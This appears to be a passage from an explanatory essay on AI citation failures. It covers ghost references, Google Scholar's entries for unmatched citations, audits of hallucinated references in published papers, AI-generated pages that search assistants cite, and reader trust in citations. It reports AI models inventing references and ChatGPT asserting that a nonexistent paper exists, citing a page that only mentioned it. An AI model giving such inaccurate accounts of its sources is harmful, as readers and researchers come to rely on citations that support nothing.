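Gao and colleagues tested a system known to choose sources by similarity. ChatGPT answered questions from memory, and software then attached the passage whose embedding best matched each sentence. Citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when ChatGPT was given five passages and cited them itself as it wrote. On a set of open-ended questions from Reddit, recall was 15.5% when software attached the passages and 51.1% when ChatGPT cited them itself.

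Choosing citations by similarity can therefore produce many that are relevant but don't support the sentence, and ChatGPT did much better when it could read the passages first. But the two systems wrote different answers. Gao and colleagues found that the answers written from memory were often correct but unlike any of the retrieved passages, so even a perfect method of choosing citations might have found no support for them. A cleaner test would be to remove the citations from the answers ChatGPT wrote with the passages in view, have the software add new ones by similarity, and compare the two sets.

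Researchers could use the donated conversations to test commercial assistants. They could take cited claims that are supported only by a page the assistant retrieved but did not cite, and compare that page with the cited one. If the cited page usually shared more words with the claim or came from a better-known website, association would be a likely explanation. If the supporting page shared just as many words with the claim and came from an equally well-known site, the assistant more likely lost track of which page the information came from, as AI-Q's orchestrator often did.

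## How a paper that does not exist gains citations

A ghost reference can gain citations as a real paper does, even though a reader can't open the source to check whether it supports a sentence. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, the education researcher Ben Williamson (2026) describes finding one under his own name. A manuscript submitted in December 2025 to a journal he helps to edit cited a 2021 article under his name, "Education governance and datafication". Williamson works on both subjects and has published in the journal named in the reference, but he never wrote the article. A web search then turned up the same title with a different journal, the year 2022 and a second author, Nelli Piattoeva, with whom he has written other work.

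In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay examined a ghost paper attributed to Williamson and Piattoeva that had 43 citations in Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Tay therefore suspects that people made at least some of the errors, perhaps by merging two real titles, since the two did publish on related subjects in 2019 and 2020. But the citing papers come from very poor sources, and Tay doubts their dates. Another reason for doubt is that the version Williamson found under both names is dated 2022, and a 2019 paper could not have cited it unless the ghost had circulated earlier with a different year.

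There is firmer evidence that people spread ghost references before chatbots did. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing, 2017) discusses "The art of writing a scientific article", a paper that never existed. The publisher Elsevier used it as a sample in its instructions for formatting references. Nearly 400 articles in the Web of Science, a citation database, cited it, and *The phantom reference strikes again* (Harzing, 2019) reports that the total had passed 500. About 90% of the references came from one series of conference proceedings, so many authors may have left the sample in a template rather than copied it from another paper.

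A ghost can also appear in many papers without copying, because language models learn from similar texts and can invent the same reference. People seldom make the same misprint independently. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a paper on this ghost. The paper found that such references combine real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable ways. The two journals fit this explanation, because someone who copied the reference would normally keep the journal's name. The 43 citations may therefore come from both copying and repeated invention.

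### How Google Scholar lists a reference it cannot match

A citation index collects documents, extracts their references, matches each reference to a document it already holds, and counts the matches. Matching can fail because of a typo, an abbreviated journal name or a missing detail. When it fails, Google Scholar may create an entry from the reference alone and label it [CITATION]. Tay suspects that Google Scholar does this only after several documents contain the same reference.

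Such an entry has a title and a citation count, but no abstract and usually no link to a text. It is useful when the work is real but the index does not include it. Tay's blog posts have such entries because academic papers have cited them. But the entry for a nonexistent paper looks just like the entry for an old book that exists only in print.

Suppose three papers cite a paper that does not exist, and Google Scholar creates an entry for it with a citation count of three. A fourth author finds the entry while searching for work on datafication and cites the paper. The count rises to four and the paper looks better established, although all four citations rest only on earlier mentions. Library software can add to this impression by turning a reference into a catalogue record with a button for requesting a copy.

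OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two indexes that many AI research tools search, appear to list only the references they can match. This stops them from creating entries for nonexistent papers. But if their matching is too loose, they may assign a nonexistent paper's citations to a real paper with a similar title.

### A page that cited the ghost as proof that it exists

Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, which was then GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the ghost paper. It replied that the paper existed and linked to a page from another journal that only contained a reference to it. The paid version, a reasoning model, sometimes identified the paper as fake because it found a social media post by the supposed authors, but its answer depended on how Tay worded the question.

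The names and the title appeared together on a real page, and ChatGPT treated this as if it had found the paper. Even a careful reader who checked that page alone for support might accept ChatGPT's answer, because a reference list implies that the papers in it exist. The reader needs a different kind of source, such as the contents page of the issue in which the article supposedly appeared.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, tested whether 13 models could tell valid references from invalid ones by giving them 50 of each, one at a time. With web search on, the models judged 38% correctly on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This result may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers reached the models through an intermediary and the search setting may not have activated each company's own tools. The references also came from an audit of published papers.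 If the valid ones were among those that the audit's software had failed to match, they were harder to verify than ordinary references.

### Letting the model write only an identifier

Some academic search tools prevent invented references by never letting the model write one. Tay describes the process in four steps.

1. The database gives every passage a unique identifier, which accompanies the passage when the system retrieves it.
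2. The model writes its answer and adds only identifiers, without any authors, titles or years.
3. Ordinary software checks that each identifier belongs to a passage the system retrieved.
4. The software replaces the identifier with the full reference from the database.

The third step catches any identifier the model makes up, but a reference with a genuine identifier is only as accurate as the database. The method therefore requires a collection with reliable records, which the open web does not provide. If the database contained an entry for the nonexistent paper attributed to Williamson and Piattoeva, the software would reproduce its invented details exactly.

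None of these steps compares the sentence with the passage. Suppose the model writes "Ibuprofen weakens the effect of low-dose aspirin" and adds the identifier of the ulcer page from the earlier example, which mentions both drugs but not how one affects the other. The identifier passes the check because the system retrieved that page. The reader then gets a reference whose details are all correct, but the page does not support the sentence. The model still chooses which identifier to write, and it can choose by association as easily as before.

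### How many ghost references reach published papers

Xu and colleagues looked for ghost references in 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security, published between 2020 and 2025. Their software extracted 2.2 million references and searched for each title in a computer science database, Google Scholar and the wider web. It flagged 2,530 whose titles had no close match. Sixteen assistants then checked each of these by hand at least twice, over about a month.

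Of the flagged references, 1,301 were valid, 490 were to websites and other non-academic sources, 136 had serious errors, and 603 were ghosts. The ghosts made up about one in 3,600 of all the references, though some may be real documents that are not public.

Between 2020 and 2024, the share of papers with at least one invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98%. In 2025 it rose to 1.61%, or about 235 papers. Chance would move that figure by only about 0.2 percentage points either way. But at the average rate of the earlier years, about 130 papers would have had one anyway, so most of the 2025 cases are not evidence of a new cause.

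The hand checks make false alarms unlikely, but the software may have missed many invalid references. Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the references it had accepted and found none that were invalid. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%. Across 2.2 million references, that rate would mean about 16,500 invalid ones, more than twenty times the number they confirmed.

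*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Searches for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed non-academic sources and corrected badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched, and a final search in Google Scholar found some of these. This method does not identify which individual papers do not exist.

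Some references had always failed to match, because of typing errors and gaps in the databases. The failure rate was fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treated that rate as the normal level of error and attributed the later increase to language models.

| Collection | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
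| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The researchers estimate that these collections would gain 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. The figure is inexact because they assumed that the trend up to August would continue for the rest of the year, and because almost two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they examined only a 10% sample of papers.

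With so many references, sampling error matters less than the assumption that ordinary failures stayed constant. If ordinary failures had risen by 0.1 percentage points, for example because authors cited more work that the databases had not yet added, the rise would explain about a quarter of the excess on arXiv and half of it on bioRxiv. It would not explain why the rates rose in all four collections, or why they were higher in fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44).

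The method also misses some ghost papers. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title if Google Scholar showed consistent evidence that several papers had cited it. The ghost paper attributed to Williamson and Piattoeva has 43 citations and would probably have passed. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of references that match no real publication but already appear in other papers, so this weakness will matter more over time.

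Both studies check only titles. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education, found references that combine a real title with entirely false authors, which a title search would accept. It confirmed by hand 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers. At one conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one hallucinated reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

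Zhao and colleagues' excess rates are roughly ten times the ghost rate that Xu and colleagues found, except on SSRN, where the gap is much wider. The two results are compatible because Xu and colleagues averaged over six years, studied only selective conferences and counted only ghosts that people had confirmed, while Zhao and colleagues' figures are for a single month near the end of a steep rise.

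Non-existent references are hard to spot because most affected papers contain only a few among many real ones. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references in arXiv submissions get past its moderators. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

### Sources that models wrote

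A search assistant can also cite a real page that another model wrote. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The assistants cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, classified 3,056 of these (16%) as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

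Allaham and Diakopoulos first tested the detector on 200 texts that people had written before 2022, and it misclassified none. It did worse on 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, labelling about 31% as human. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-generated pages among those cited and raised no false alarms, the true share would be about 23% (16 ÷ 0.69). But the news articles may not resemble the cited pages, and some may have had human authors.

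An AI-generated page can be accurate, and Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether these pages were. They found some on government sites, and the detector could also flag text that a researcher had used a model to polish. But if one model writes a claim from memory and another cites the page, a reader who follows the link will find the claim there, although perhaps nobody has checked it.

### Why few readers notice

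In Xu and colleagues' survey of 94 researchers, 41.5% admitted pasting formatted references into their papers without checking them. Of the 30 who answered questions about reviewing other people's papers, 23 did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Most respondents get their references from Google Scholar's "Cite" button, and such buttons can spread errors by themselves. Sixteen of the conference papers gave the same wrong title for a real paper, and Xu and colleagues found that the button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference submissions, produced that title.

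Readers of chatbot answers seem to check even less. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ten questions each and rate their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see no citations, one or five. Some of those who saw citations got the top Google results for the answer, while others got random links from earlier participants' questions.

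Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, although random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. The statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of these results, because they appear to treat about 3,000 ratings as independent when each person supplied ten.

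The citations appeared as numbers, and participants could see a web address only by moving the mouse over one. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). In the other answers, a random citation looked exactly like a relevant one. The researchers searched for the relevant links after ChatGPT had answered, so even these were post-rationalized by design and were not its sources.

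Participants who checked a citation rated the answer lower on average. This does not show that checking lowered their trust, because they chose when to check and may have done so when they already had doubts. Answers with random citations that people had checked averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Checking also meant only looking at an address, so the experiment does not show how trust changes when people open a page and find that it doesn't support the answer.

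### Models that believe an invented source

A false attribution can mislead a model too. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) collected about 82,000 false claims, including one that the Backstreet Boys formed in 1998. They gave each claim to three models, both on its own and with an invented attribution such as "Experts at PopCulture.com claim that". The attribution named either a random organisation or one whose name suited the subject. Another model, GPT-4.1, judged whether each reply contained a hallucination.

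| Model | Claim alone | With a random source | With a suitable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0% | 63.6% | 61.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 53.3% | 45.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 62.5% | 77.9% | 70.8% |

Suitable sources misled the models slightly less than random ones did. If the models accepted a source because its name usually appears with the subject, suitable sources should have misled them more. The presence of a source may therefore have mattered more than whether it suited the subject, much as random links raised the trust of human readers.

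This comparison is uncertain because the judge, GPT-4.1, was right only 75.2% of the time on a separate test and could not look up whether a source had made a claim. Mao and colleagues told it to judge the claim rather than the source, but it sometimes marked a reply as hallucinated because the source was implausible, which would inflate the rates for random sources in particular. The three models are also old and small by current standards, and the prompts named organisations rather than specific papers. To test whether an invented paper has the same effect, researchers could give current models the same false claims with complete ghost references and have people judge the replies.
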